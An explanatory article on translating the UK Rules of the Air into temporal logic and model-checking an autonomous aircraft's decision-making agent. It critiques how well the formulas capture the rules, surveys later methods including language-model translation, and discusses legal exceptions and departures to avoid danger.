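# Formalizing the Rules of the Air and justified rule-breaking for autonomous aircraft

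## The Rules of the Air, the software pilot and model checking

The Rules of the Air are the legal rules on how pilots must fly aircraft in relation to each other, the ground and air traffic control. They set out who gives way when two aircraft meet, how low a pilot may fly over a town, and when an aircraft needs permission to move on an airfield. They were written for licensed human pilots and leave a good deal to the pilot's judgement, including whether following a rule would be dangerous. An unmanned aircraft that makes its own decisions has to fit in with traffic that follows these rules, so someone has to show that its software follows them too. Between 2011 and 2014, a group at the University of Liverpool tried to do this by translating some of the rules into formal logic and having a computer check the decisions of a simulated software pilot against them.

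### Where the rules come from

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the worldwide standard for the rules of the air in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO. National and regional laws give this standard legal force. In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (2015), Patchett, Jump and Fisher treat Annex 2 as the overarching document and Part 91 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations as its American equivalent. The European Union's common text is the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA).

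The Liverpool studies used the UK's Rules of the Air Regulations 2007, as reprinted by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in CAP 393. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) estimated the regulations at around 15,000 words plus images, and formalised three of the rules. The 2007 regulations are no longer in force. SERA replaced most of them, and the UK's Rules of the Air Regulations 2015 cover what SERA leaves to national law. Britain kept SERA in domestic law after leaving the EU. The paragraph numbers in the Liverpool papers therefore refer to superseded regulations, although basic conventions such as turning right when meeting head-on still apply.

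### The gap a missing pilot leaves

The safety of a crewed aircraft depends on two systems. The manufacturer gives a regulator evidence that the design meets the airworthiness rules, and the regulator issues a type certificate. The pilot separately earns a licence. The manufacturer never has to prove anything about the pilot's decisions, because the process assumes that a suitably qualified crew will be on board. Patchett and his co-authors call the two halves "Safe to Fly – Flown Safely".

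When software replaces the pilot, the decisions a licensed pilot used to make become part of the product the manufacturer supplies. The rules for certifying equipment were not written for such decisions. Patchett and colleagues discuss the main one, paragraph 1309 of the European certification specifications, which ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity, allowing fewer than one minor failure per thousand flight hours and fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion. Early in a design, engineers also ask whether each function might operate when it should not, fail to operate when it should, or operate wrongly. Those questions suit a fuel pump but give little help in judging whether a program was right to turn left instead of right. Crewed aircraft offer no precedent, because nobody certifies a pilot's choices, and pilot licensing does not help because it examines people.

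Having a remote pilot on the ground only partly closes the gap. In its 2011 guidance, ICAO called a remote pilot essential for unmanned aircraft flying near other civil traffic. But a data link can fail, and a remotely piloted aircraft then becomes fully autonomous, even if only briefly, as Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. They assume that a remote pilot can take over at any point, but they verify the case in which no one does.

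Manufacturers wanted settled regulations before they invested in an autonomous aircraft, while regulators wanted an aircraft to examine before they wrote the regulations. The CAA's guidance at the time set three general requirements for an unmanned aircraft. It had to be no less safe than a manned one, equivalent to it in behaviour, and transparent to other airspace users, meaning that pilots and controllers should not have to treat it differently. Equivalence in behaviour is hard to test because human pilots' behaviour is hard to analyse. The Liverpool proposal was to use the Rules of the Air as a written stand-in for the behaviour of a competent pilot, and to show that the program's choices conform to them.

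This is a sensible but incomplete place to start. According to the 2011 paper, conformity with the rules would be only one piece of evidence in a certification case, and good pilots do many things that no rule requires. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, also see an opportunity in replacing the pilot with a program. A conventional safety argument has to assume that the human pilot intends to fly safely, but with the right kind of program, an analyst can inspect the program's intentions directly.

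### The Executive

In the Liverpool studies, a program called the Executive stands in for the pilot. It flies a simulated aircraft, registration VEC123, built at the Virtual Engineering Centre, a University of Liverpool project with several aerospace firms as partners. The Executive makes only the large decisions: when to taxi, when to call air traffic control, and whether to abandon the planned route. A flight control system, in effect an autopilot, works out the engine and control-surface inputs needed to carry out each decision. If the Executive issues turnToHeading(0), for example, the flight control system turns the aircraft until it points north.

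*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) argues against describing decisions and flight dynamics together in a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which equations govern how quantities such as speed and position change within each state. Verification of such models scales badly as the decisions become more complex, and the analyst usually has to treat the whole system as one unit. Separating the decision-maker lets the analyst examine it alone, but the results then depend on assumptions about the layers below. When the 2014 paper reports that the Executive obeys a rule, it assumes that the route planner returns sound routes and that the flight control system follows them.

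The Executive is a rational agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. These are stored in the program's memory, so an investigator can look up which belief and which goal led to a turn. A neural network might fly the aircraft just as independently, but the reasons for its actions would often be opaque.

A belief here is an entry in the program's store of information, in the form of a logical statement such as altitude(1000). A goal is an entry for something the program is to achieve, perform or maintain. Both words come from the belief–desire–intention model of agent programming, and the Liverpool group uses them as a metaphor, with no claim that the program has a mind. The plans connect the two, and each has the same form:

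event : guard <- deeds

The event is a change that makes the plan a candidate, such as a new belief arriving from a sensor. The guard is a list of conditions on the Executive's current beliefs and goals. If all the conditions hold, the program carries out the deeds, which may send a message, add a belief or delete one.

One plan from the 2014 paper covers the moment before the aircraft first moves. Its event is the Executive's own turn in the cycle in which it attends to its subsystems. The guard requires the Executive to believe five things: the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, the Executive has been waiting for an answer about taxi clearance, air traffic control has given clearance, the aircraft's position is known, and its fuel level is known. If the guard holds, the Executive deletes the note that it is waiting for air traffic control, asks the route planner for a taxi route from the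 current position with the current fuel, and notes that it is waiting for the planner. The commands "lock" and "unlock" make all this a single step that nothing can interrupt. Other plans cover the cases in which some information has not yet arrived, and in those the Executive just continues the cycle.

Seven subsystems supply the information:

- air traffic control communications, which handle clearances and instructions;
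- the detect-and-avoid sensor, which does what a pilot does by looking out of the window;
- the environment subsystem, which reports bad weather, closed airspace and other notices;
- the fuel subsystem;
- the navigation subsystem, which reports the aircraft's position;
- the planner, which generates routes for the Executive to inspect;
- the vehicle subsystem, which reports the aircraft's health and keeps track of the phase of flight.

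The Executive queries them one after another instead of letting them all send messages at any time. This prevents data from overloading the Executive and reduces the number of situations that a verification tool has to explore.

Designers choose how much detail a belief contains. A sensor might detect an aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots. The Executive could store those exact figures, round them, or keep only the conclusion that separation from the other aircraft is safe. The last option makes verification far easier, but it leaves the distance unavailable to any rule that mentions one.

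A mission runs through up to eleven flight phases. The aircraft waits at the ramp, taxis, holds short of the runway, lines up, stands ready, takes off, cruises, approaches, lands, and taxis to the ramp at its destination. The remaining phase is "emergency avoid", which the Executive enters when it believes another aircraft poses a collision hazard and leaves when the hazard has passed. Many of the plans depend on the current phase, because the same information calls for different actions on the ground and in the air.

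### Exploring every run

Model checking automatically explores all possible runs of a model or program to determine whether a property, which is a formula meant to express a requirement, holds in every run. Testing shows only how a program behaves in the cases an engineer selects.

The model checker evaluates the property in the program's initial state, then in each state that follows. Where two or more things could happen next (clearance arrives, or it does not), it follows one branch to the end, goes back, and follows the others. If a run violates the property, the checker stops and prints the states that led to the violation, which gives the programmer a concrete example of the fault. If it checks every branch without finding a violation, the property holds in every run of the model.

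Most of the branching comes from the environment model, which represents the world and the sensors that report on it. In the 2011 study, this model left out the airspace, positions and other aircraft, and consisted of components that could send the Executive an alert, a navigation message or a clearance at any moment. The model checker therefore tried the possible orders in which these messages might arrive, including some that would never occur on a real flight. This errs on the side of caution when the requirement is that something bad must never happen. A program that behaves well under every sequence of messages also behaves well under the realistic ones, provided that the model includes every message the real sensors could send. However, the impossible sequences can also produce false alarms, which are violations that could not occur on a real flight.

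Checking every case takes a lot of computation. Ten independent yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations, and each further input doubles the number. This growth, called the state space explosion, is the main limit on the method, and it is why the Liverpool group worked to keep the Executive's beliefs coarse and limit the messages from its subsystems.

### A logic for "always", "eventually" and "until"

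A requirement on a pilot usually concerns a stretch of time, and ordinary logic has no convenient way to express that. The Liverpool group used linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. LTL treats a run as a sequence of states. A simple statement such as "landed" is true or false in each state, and the temporal operators make claims about the sequence:

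- □p, read "always p", is true if p holds now and in every later state. The formula □¬fuelExhausted, where ¬ means "not", is true of a flight on which the tanks never run dry.
- ◇p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds now or in some later state. The formula ◇landed is true of any flight that ends on the ground.
- p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds at some point and p holds in every state before that point. The formula holdingShort U lineUpClearance is true if the aircraft stays at the holding point up to the moment when clearance to line up arrives.

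The operators are stricter than the English words in some ways and looser in others. "Until" requires the awaited event to happen, so if clearance never comes, an aircraft that holds for ever makes the last formula false, even though its pilot has done nothing wrong. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a landing after ten hours satisfies it as well as a landing after ten minutes. The position of "always" matters too. With ⇒ for "implies", □(x ⇒ y) means that whenever x is true, y is true at that same moment, while x ⇒ □y means that if x is true now, y must hold from now on. If x is "another aircraft is approaching" and y is "turning right", the first formula requires the aircraft to be turning right whenever another is approaching, while the second requires it to keep turning right for ever if another is approaching now.

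To describe an agent's reasoning, the group added operators that refer to the contents of its memory and to its actions. Dennis and colleagues define them for a named agent, here the Executive:

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B f (belief) | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs | B altitude(1000) |
| G f (goal) | f is among the agent's goals | G missionComplete |
| I f (intention) | f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan for it | I missionComplete |
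| A f (action) | the last action to change the environment was f, by this agent | A turnToHeading(0) |

These definitions are deliberately simple. The tool evaluates a belief by checking a data structure in the running program. Only a single basic statement can follow the B, so one belief cannot contain another. The Executive can take account of another pilot's intention only if that intention is among its beliefs as a plain fact.

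The belief and goal operators can be combined with the temporal ones. The formula □(B lowFuel ⇒ ◇G divert) is true if, whenever the Executive believes that fuel is low, it sooner or later acquires the goal of diverting. Such a formula checks the Executive's decisions given its beliefs, which may be false. If the fuel gauge sticks at full, the Executive never believes that fuel is low, so the property holds even if the tank runs empty. Fisher and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that no one can build a perfect model of the real world, so a guarantee about outcomes would rest on hidden assumptions. They add that people already judge one another this way, calling a person's conduct safe if they competently took the safest option given what they knew. The defence is fair as an account of blame, but passengers in other aircraft care about the outcome. For them, the value of the result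 depends on how reliable the sensors behind the Executive's beliefs are, which needs a separate analysis.

### The tools

Four pieces of software recur in the Liverpool work.

- SPIN is a general-purpose model checker that Bell Laboratories began developing in the 1980s. It checks models in a language called PROMELA against LTL formulas, and *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) groups it with the tools for systems that have finitely many states.
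- PRISM is a model checker for systems with probabilities in them. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer version of the first study, used it to represent a sensor that sometimes misses an approaching aircraft.
- Gwendolen is the programming language of the Executive, with beliefs, goals and plans built in.
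- AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, is a model checker for agent programs. It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool for Java software, and understands the belief, goal, intention and action operators.

SPIN checked a simple PROMELA version of the Executive in milliseconds, but someone had to write that version by hand, and a proof about it is of little use if it differs from the software on the aircraft. AJPF checks the Gwendolen program itself, which gives a regulator better evidence but takes minutes or hours. One successful check in the 2014 paper took just under two hours to explore 365 states, because moving from one state to the next can require executing a large amount of Java code.

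*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) describes how AJPF can automatically generate a model from the agent program and pass it to SPIN or PRISM for checking. The slow step of generating the model then happens once instead of once per property. This also moves the logical checking to SPIN, whose code has been used for decades, whereas the paper acknowledges much weaker assurance that AJPF's own checking algorithm is correct. The drawback for certification is that a regulator who accepts evidence from a tool wants proof that the tool is sound, and both tools would now need that proof.

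## Turning a written rule into a formula

The Rules of the Air are written in English, so someone must translate a rule into a formula before a model checker can use it. This means deciding which words of the rule become statements that are true or false in each state, and which temporal operators join them. These decisions determine what a successful check proves, because the model checker compares the program with the formula rather than with the English rule.

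### The head-on rule, step by step

The head-on rule in the UK's 2007 regulations covers two airborne aircraft that meet "head-on, or approximately so", and are in "danger of collision". Each must then "alter its course to the right".

The sentence has a condition and a duty, so its skeleton is an implication. The rule applies throughout a flight, so the implication goes inside an "always". A first draft that stays close to the wording would be:

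□((headOn ∧ inTheAir ∧ dangerOfCollision) ⇒ alterCourseRight)

where ∧ means "and". The draft already differs from the sentence in one respect. The rule gives a duty to both pilots, and it works because each can count on the other to turn the same way. The formula describes only one aircraft. It keeps the Executive's half of the arrangement and contains nothing about what the Executive may expect from the other pilot.

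The translator then has to tie each statement to something in the program. The simple PROMELA model that Webster and colleagues built in 2011 represented other traffic only by an alert from a sensor unit, and recorded in a variable which way the aircraft was turning. Their formula for SPIN was therefore:

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

The formula reduces the whole condition to one signal, an alert from the sensor unit, so "approximately so" and "danger of collision" now mean whatever triggers that alert. A pilot who sees another aircraft slightly off the nose has to judge whether the rule applies, but the Executive gets that judgement from the sensor unit. In the group's later flight simulation, the placeholder sensor reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet and did not work out whether it was on a collision course.

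The formula also changes the duty. The rule requires the aircraft to "alter course", which means making a change, but direction = Right describes a state. An aircraft already turning right for some other reason when the object appears therefore satisfies the formula without changing what it is doing. The formula doesn't specify how sharply the aircraft should turn, but neither does the rule.

For the Gwendolen program, the group rewrote both sides as beliefs:

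□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

This version would hold even on an aircraft with jammed controls, as long as the Executive believed that it was turning right.

Simplifying this much makes sense because LTL has no arithmetic, and engineers can test separately whether a sensor recognises head-on traffic. But if the sensor misses the traffic, the aircraft keeps flying straight at it and the formula still holds, as with the stuck fuel gauge.

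### The three rules of 2011

Webster and colleagues wanted rules that were clear, unambiguous and relevant to an ordinary flight from taxi to landing. They left out rules with specific heights and distances, which their model could not represent, and rules that depend on likelihood, expectation or the other pilot's intention. From the remaining rules, they chose two that cover abilities an autonomous aircraft needs. The head-on rule covers avoiding other traffic, and the rule against taxiing without permission covers asking a human before certain actions. They also included the rule that aircraft near an aerodrome turn left, since it can clash with the head-on rule.

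This is a reasonable way to start, but it makes the three rules a poor sample of the regulations. The study could show that some rules can be translated into logic without much trouble, but not how many.

The left-turn rule requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. The SPIN formula was:

□((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right))

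Here toldOtherwise stands for several things that could make a right turn correct, including a controller's instruction, a signal on the ground and the local pattern of traffic. The formula forbids right turns rather than requiring left ones, which is a fair reading because the rule limits the turns a pilot makes without obliging anyone to turn. However, it covers only turns made while the navigation system is signalling for a change of heading, so the Executive could turn right for no reason without violating it.

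The taxi rule was the easiest to translate:

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance)

"No taxiing without permission" has the same logical form as "if taxiing, then permission". Permission also arrives as a message, so the Executive doesn't have to make a judgement. The formula covers only taxiing out to the runway, but the rule also requires permission to taxi after landing.

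The group used SPIN to verify that the PROMELA model satisfied all three formulas. They then wrote a fuller Executive in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and used AJPF to verify that it satisfied the belief versions of the three formulas. Each AJPF check took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds in SPIN.

The two sets of formulas differ slightly because the Gwendolen version of the left-turn formula omits the condition that no object is approaching. If the Executive believed that it was near an aerodrome, had to change heading and had no instruction to the contrary, and also believed that an object was approaching, the head-on formula would require it to believe that its direction was to the right, and the left-turn formula would require it not to. Both formulas held in every run, so the Executive can never have had all those beliefs at once. The program's own priorities, rather than the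 formulas, prevented the two rules from conflicting.

The order of steps in the Executive's avoidance plan also limits what the head-on formula can detect. After a report of an approaching object, the plan deletes the belief that normal flight is under way, changes the stored direction to "right", adds the belief that the aircraft is in emergency avoidance, and only then adds the belief objectIsApproaching. In the plans printed in the paper, the Executive therefore adds objectIsApproaching after it has decided to turn, and the sensor's message is stored separately. This order guarantees that the two beliefs in the formula appear together. However, an Executive that ignored the sensor's message entirely would also satisfy the formula, because it would never acquire the belief that triggers the duty.

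Checking the formula does catch other mistakes. Webster and colleagues planted an error that made the Executive start its avoiding turn to the right and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the error when it checked the head-on formula.

### The seven requirements of 2014

Three years later, Webster and colleagues turned seven requirements from the Rules of the Air into formulas and checked a more capable Executive against them. It satisfied all the formulas.

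| Requirement in the rules | What the formula requires of the Executive |
|---|---|
| Turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on with danger of collision | If it believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency-avoid phase |
| Take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with clearance | The same formula |
| Do not fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision | The same formula |
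| Do not taxi without permission | Whenever it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has taxi clearance (with similar formulas for lining up and taking off) |
| Stay 500 feet away from people, vessels, vehicles and structures | If it believes the sensor has given a 500-foot alert in flight, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency-avoid phase |
| Over a town, stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 600 metres | The same, with a 1,000-foot alert |
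| Do not set out for an aerodrome in a control zone without radio contact if the forecast there is poor | If it is at the ramp and believes that these conditions hold, it believes from then on that it is at the ramp |

The clearance formulas again fit their rule well. The 1,000-foot formula is weaker than its rule, because it allows the aircraft to fly too low as long as the Executive responds at some point. The alert stands in for the town, the obstacle, the 600-metre radius and the clause that lets the CAA give written permission to fly lower. The response is also an odd match for the rule. The paper describes the emergency-avoid phase as one in which the planner produces a route to the right, around an intruder, but an aircraft that is too low over a town needs to climb. The formula doesn't specify a climb, so the planner has to work that out.

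The weather formula errs in the opposite direction. Its rule concerns a pilot who cannot reach air traffic control at the destination by radio. If the available reports and forecasts indicate that the aircraft will arrive in visibility below 10 kilometres or under a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet, the pilot may not begin the flight. In outline, the formula is:

□(atRamp ∧ noRadioContact ∧ poorWeather ∧ controlZone ⇒ □atRamp)

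The second "always" makes the ban permanent. If the fog lifts an hour later, a human pilot may leave, but the formula requires the Executive to stay at the ramp for the rest of the run. A closer translation would put "does not begin the flight" after the arrow without another "always", so the ban would last only as long as the conditions did. The stricter version is safe, but one bad forecast could permanently ground an aircraft built to satisfy it.

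### Three duties, one formula

The first three requirements in the table are different legal duties, and all of them became:

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Webster and colleagues note that requirements and formulas need not match one to one, and argue that this formula is adequate for each of the three duties.

The paper leaves the word "right", which was in the 2011 formula, out of its formula for the head-on rule because the planner responds to the emergency-avoid phase by calculating a route to the right of the intruder. If a faulty planner sent the aircraft left, the flight would break the rule but still satisfy the formula. Almost all the evidence that the aircraft turns the correct way would have to come from tests of the planner and the flight control system, and the paper assumes that both work.

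The formula can express the duty to take "all possible measures" as entering the emergency-avoid phase, because that is the only thing this Executive can do about an intruder. Under the rule, having clearance is also no excuse. The formula respects this without mentioning clearance, because it covers every run, including those in which the aircraft has clearance.

The weakness of this argument is that it defines "possible" by what the program was designed to do. An Executive that could also climb, slow down or radio the other pilot would have to do more to meet the same standard, so a designer could lighten the duty by giving the program fewer options. For a human pilot, what is possible depends on the aircraft and the situation, and a regulator would presumably want a similar standard here. The verification can show that the Executive uses the one measure it has, but not whether the design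 should give it more.

The duty not to create a danger of collision applies earlier than the other two. A pilot can break it by flying needlessly close to another aircraft, before any emergency begins. The formula only takes effect once the Executive believes there is an intruder, so an Executive that steered towards other traffic and then swerved away would always satisfy it. Webster and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the sensor always detects an intruder and notifies the Executive, and that the planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. The second assumption comes close to assuming that the aircraft obeys the rule.

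Even if these assumptions are sound, the three rules marked as verified rest on one piece of evidence, which is that the Executive starts an avoidance manoeuvre when it is informed of an intruder. A regulator who saw the three marks might think there were three pieces of evidence.

### A response with no deadline

Because "eventually" has no deadline, an avoidance manoeuvre that comes too late can still satisfy the 2014 formula. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 150 knots each close at about 500 feet per second, so a ten-second delay brings them about 5,000 feet closer.

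The formula does not require the response to concern the same intruder. If the Executive did not respond to one aircraft but entered the emergency-avoid phase an hour later because of another, the later manoeuvre would make the formula true for both. The model checker would not have detected a collision in the first encounter, because the environment model for these checks contained only sensor messages and no positions.

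The new formula is better than the one from 2011 in one respect, because it can expose an Executive that believes there is an intruder but never reacts, which the earlier formula could miss. An "eventually" also allows for the steps the Executive needs between acquiring a belief and acting on it. A formula that required the belief and the action in the same state could fail during those steps even if the program worked correctly.

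Other logics can set a deadline. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, in which operators carry time limits. With such an operator, the formula would become:

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇[0,T] B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The Executive would now have to respond within T units of time. The model would need a clock, because the states in an ordinary LTL run come in order but have no fixed duration. Someone would also have to choose T, because the head-on rule gives no time limit in seconds. A sensible limit depends on the aircraft's closing speed and the sensor's detection range.

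Rules that state a time are easier to turn into formulas. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) covers procedures for radio exchanges, some of which set deadlines in seconds. Its monitor attaches a timestamp to every observation, because observations arrive at irregular intervals and their order alone does not show how much time has passed. One of its standard patterns requires a response within a time limit, and another forbids something for a limited time. Each pattern has blanks for the relevant statements and the number of seconds, so it can be used for many procedures.

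A monitor checks what the aircraft does in operation, whereas a model checker is used before flight to explore what it could do. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) suggests using both, since checks like the Liverpool ones assume that the sensors are correct. For the head-on rule, a monitor with a clock could record how long the Executive took to react on a real flight. It would report a late turn only once the turn was late, unless it could predict the violation in time to prevent it.

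### How much of the rulebook can go into logic

Sogokon and colleagues conclude that formalising the Rules of the Air in their entirety "would not be practically feasible", because the regulations are long and some passages have more than one reasonable interpretation. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) state that turning written standards in general into formal specifications that tools can check is currently "not possible". Michael Fisher had tried this kind of work himself as a co-author of both Liverpool verification papers.

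Webster and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2011 study. They expected quite a few of the rules to be as straightforward as their three, and thought it feasible to establish compliance with at least some of them. Their view is compatible with the first two if those are about whole documents and theirs is about selected rules.

Length seems the weaker of the two reasons for pessimism. A team could work through 15,000 words if each sentence took an afternoon, and the formulas above are all short. The difficulty is in deciding what a sentence requires and defending that decision. The 1,000-foot formula was easy to write but represents its rule poorly. Sogokon and colleagues describe a similar problem on the roads, where researchers formalising German overtaking rules had to define "endangered" precisely before they could continue. The Liverpool group left "danger of collision" for a sensor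 to detect, so the sensor's designers still have to define it.

The Liverpool results are therefore narrower than a short summary may suggest. Luckcuck says the work encoded the CAA's Rules of the Air and verified that the agent always abides by them, but does not mention how few rules it covered. The group described its own work more carefully in 2015, when Patchett and colleagues wrote that the verification showed the software's decisions matching the pilot's "at a basic level".

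### Other rulebooks and other logics

Later researchers have tried different logics on other aviation rules. Varanasi, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, encoded the general safety rules of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, an American association for people who fly model aircraft. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of proof for something else. This suits rules that forbid an action unless some condition is met. One rule allows a member to fly a model weighing more than 55 pounds only if the association's programme for large models has certified it. The encoding is:

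`violation_7 :- aircraft_weighs_above_55_pounds, not certified_by_ama_large_program.`

The symbol ":-" means "if". A model that weighs more than 55 pounds violates rule 7 if the program cannot prove that it has the certificate.

The team turned ten rules into 15 lines of this kind. The operator answers a series of yes-or-no questions before flying, and the program lists any violations, explains them in English and finds the smallest set of answers that would have to change for the flight to comply. A check took 86 milliseconds on average. This approach includes almost no notion of time, so it works well for a checklist but poorly for a rule about what to do when another aircraft appears.

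Speed is not evidence that the translation is right, and some of the printed rules are doubtful. One rule forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner", and the program treats operators as careless or reckless if they have a history of violations. A careful pilot with an old violation would therefore fail, while a reckless beginner would pass. Another rule calls for a spotter "when appropriate", but the encoding reports a violation whenever a model aircraft without a spotter encounters a human-carrying aircraft. Two more rules appear to be missing a "not". The association requires a safety line between aircraft and spectators, yet the encoding reports a violation when the operator uses one. It also reports a violation when autopilot users follow the association's autopilot programme. The solver cannot find such mistakes because it has no access to what the rules were meant to require.

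*Follow The Rules* (2022) uses signal temporal logic to encode airport traffic patterns, a subject close to that of the Liverpool left-turn rule. Near an airport without a control tower, pilots in the United States follow a rectangular pattern set out by the Federal Aviation Administration. The paper's method uses the formulas to guide a search for the aircraft's next action, and combines this search with a model that learns from demonstrations by human pilots. Because signal temporal logic works with measured quantities such as position, a formula can describe where the aircraft should be at each stage of the landing.

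The work also shows why it can be awkward to judge a rule here as simply "obeyed" or "broken". Pilots fly the pattern differently depending on their aircraft, the weather, their experience and what they see, and the regulations do not prescribe an exact path, so many different landings are acceptable. One way to handle this is to guide the planner with the formula and take the details from examples of human flying. This gives a different kind of assurance from the Liverpool checks, because guiding a planner's search with the formula does not show that the planner will comply on every run.

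### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand takes expertise and time, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead. The closest example in aerospace is *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which uses 112 written software requirements from two real systems. A typical requirement concerns how a program should combine readings from two inertial navigation units.

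That example contains the word "unless", which the left-turn rule also uses. The software had to keep using a weighted average of the two readings unless certain conditions occurred. The correct formula needs an "until", because the averaging must continue up to the moment one of those conditions occurs. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, treated "unless" as a simple "not" and left out the "until". NL2SPEC, a dedicated translation tool, gave consistent results but made the same mistake.

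The left-turn formula, by contrast, needs only a simple "not". Near an aerodrome, the Executive must not turn right at any moment when nobody has told it otherwise, and no activity has to continue until an instruction comes. The same English word therefore needs different operators in two aviation requirements, and the translator has to understand the activity to choose between them. Regulations often only imply their nested conditions and time relations. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, language models are good at picking out isolated facts but struggle to combine such conditions and relations, especially when they are implicit.

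Other recent systems translate the instructions a user gives a drone. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) turns a user's request into signal temporal logic and passes it to a program that plans a route. If no route satisfies the whole formula, the system can relax some of the user's goals and try again. Relaxing goals is reasonable when, for example, the user asks for visits to five places and the battery lasts for only four. A planner could not treat the head-on rule this way, because the law gives it no general permission to drop a rule when a route is hard to find.

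Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, keep regulations in their original words instead of translating them into logic. Their assistant finds relevant passages in European guidance on drone operations, answers questions with citations to those passages, and leaves the conclusions to a human expert. This avoids losing meaning in translation, but it provides no formula for a model checker to test.

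Someone has to check each formula a language model produces, but the people who know the rules best, such as pilots and regulators, usually cannot read temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this problem for requirements in general. It asks the model to explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and it discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. A timeline of the 2014 head-on formula could show a pilot at a glance that the formula allows the avoiding manoeuvre at any later time. An explanation written by the model is less dependable, because a model that mistranslates "unless" may give an explanation that does not match the formula it wrote.

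## Exceptions, precedence between rules, and departure to avoid danger

The formulas so far allow two verdicts: either the Executive does what the rule requires, or it breaks the rule. Pilots work with finer distinctions. A pilot can fail to do what a rule seems to require and still be flying correctly, and this can happen in three ways:

- An exception is a condition in the text of a rule under which the rule does not apply.
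- Precedence is an ordering of two rules that decides which one gives way when a pilot cannot follow both.
- Departure is not following a rule, under a legal clause that lets the pilot do so to avoid danger.

The same manoeuvre can fall under any of them. Suppose a pilot turns right near an aerodrome, where the rule is to turn left.

| Case | Reason for the right turn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | The controller has authorised it | Correct, because the left-turn rule does not apply |
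| Precedence | Another aircraft is approaching head-on | Correct, because the head-on rule prevails over the left-turn rule |
| Departure | A parachutist is drifting down on the left | Correct, because the law lets the pilot break the rule to avoid the danger |
| Excused violation | The pilot mistook a garbled radio call for permission | Wrong, but the pilot may deserve little blame |
| Plain violation | The turn saves two minutes | Wrong, with no excuse |

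A departure and an excused violation are easy to confuse because the pilot may escape punishment for either, but a specification should permit only the departure. The pilot who avoids the parachutist should do the same next time, and so should a program in that position. The pilot who misheard the radio turned by mistake, so a specification that counted the turn as correct would permit faulty behavior.

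In British law, article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009* (2009), which was in force when the Liverpool group began its work, similarly made it an offence to contravene the Rules of the Air but "lawful" to depart from them to avoid immediate danger. A pilot who departed from the rules for that reason therefore committed no offence.

### What "told otherwise" leaves out

Webster and colleagues shortened the exception in the left-turn rule to "unless [told otherwise]" (their brackets). The original, rule 12 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* (2007), requires a pilot near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left, and either to conform to the pattern of traffic formed by aircraft intending to land or to keep clear of it. Ground signals can lift only the duty to turn left, while an authorisation from the aerodrome's air traffic control unit can lift both duties.

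On a strict reading, the rule makes conforming to the traffic pattern a separate duty rather than an exception to turning left, so the pattern does not belong under the formula's condition toldOtherwise. If the aircraft ahead are all turning right without authorisation from a signal or a controller, a pilot can satisfy both duties only by staying out of the pattern, but the formula would let the pilot join it.

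A single yes-or-no condition also loses the content of the instruction. Ground signals might indicate right-hand turns before the controller tells one aircraft to turn left. Somebody has told the pilot otherwise, so toldOtherwise is true, and the formula allows a right turn against the controller's instruction. This caused no problem in the 2011 model, where the simulated controller only granted or refused permission to taxi. In a fuller model, the condition would have to record who gave the instruction and the direction of the turn.

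Other exceptions in the 2007 regulations are easier for a program to test, because each depends on a fact that somebody could load into the Executive's beliefs. An aircraft with right of way must normally hold its course and speed, but one flying under a police air operator's certificate need not. A glider overtaking another glider in the United Kingdom may pass on either side. An aircraft without radio must not set out for an aerodrome with a poor forecast unless the commander (the older British term for the pilot in command) has obtained permission from the destination before take-off.

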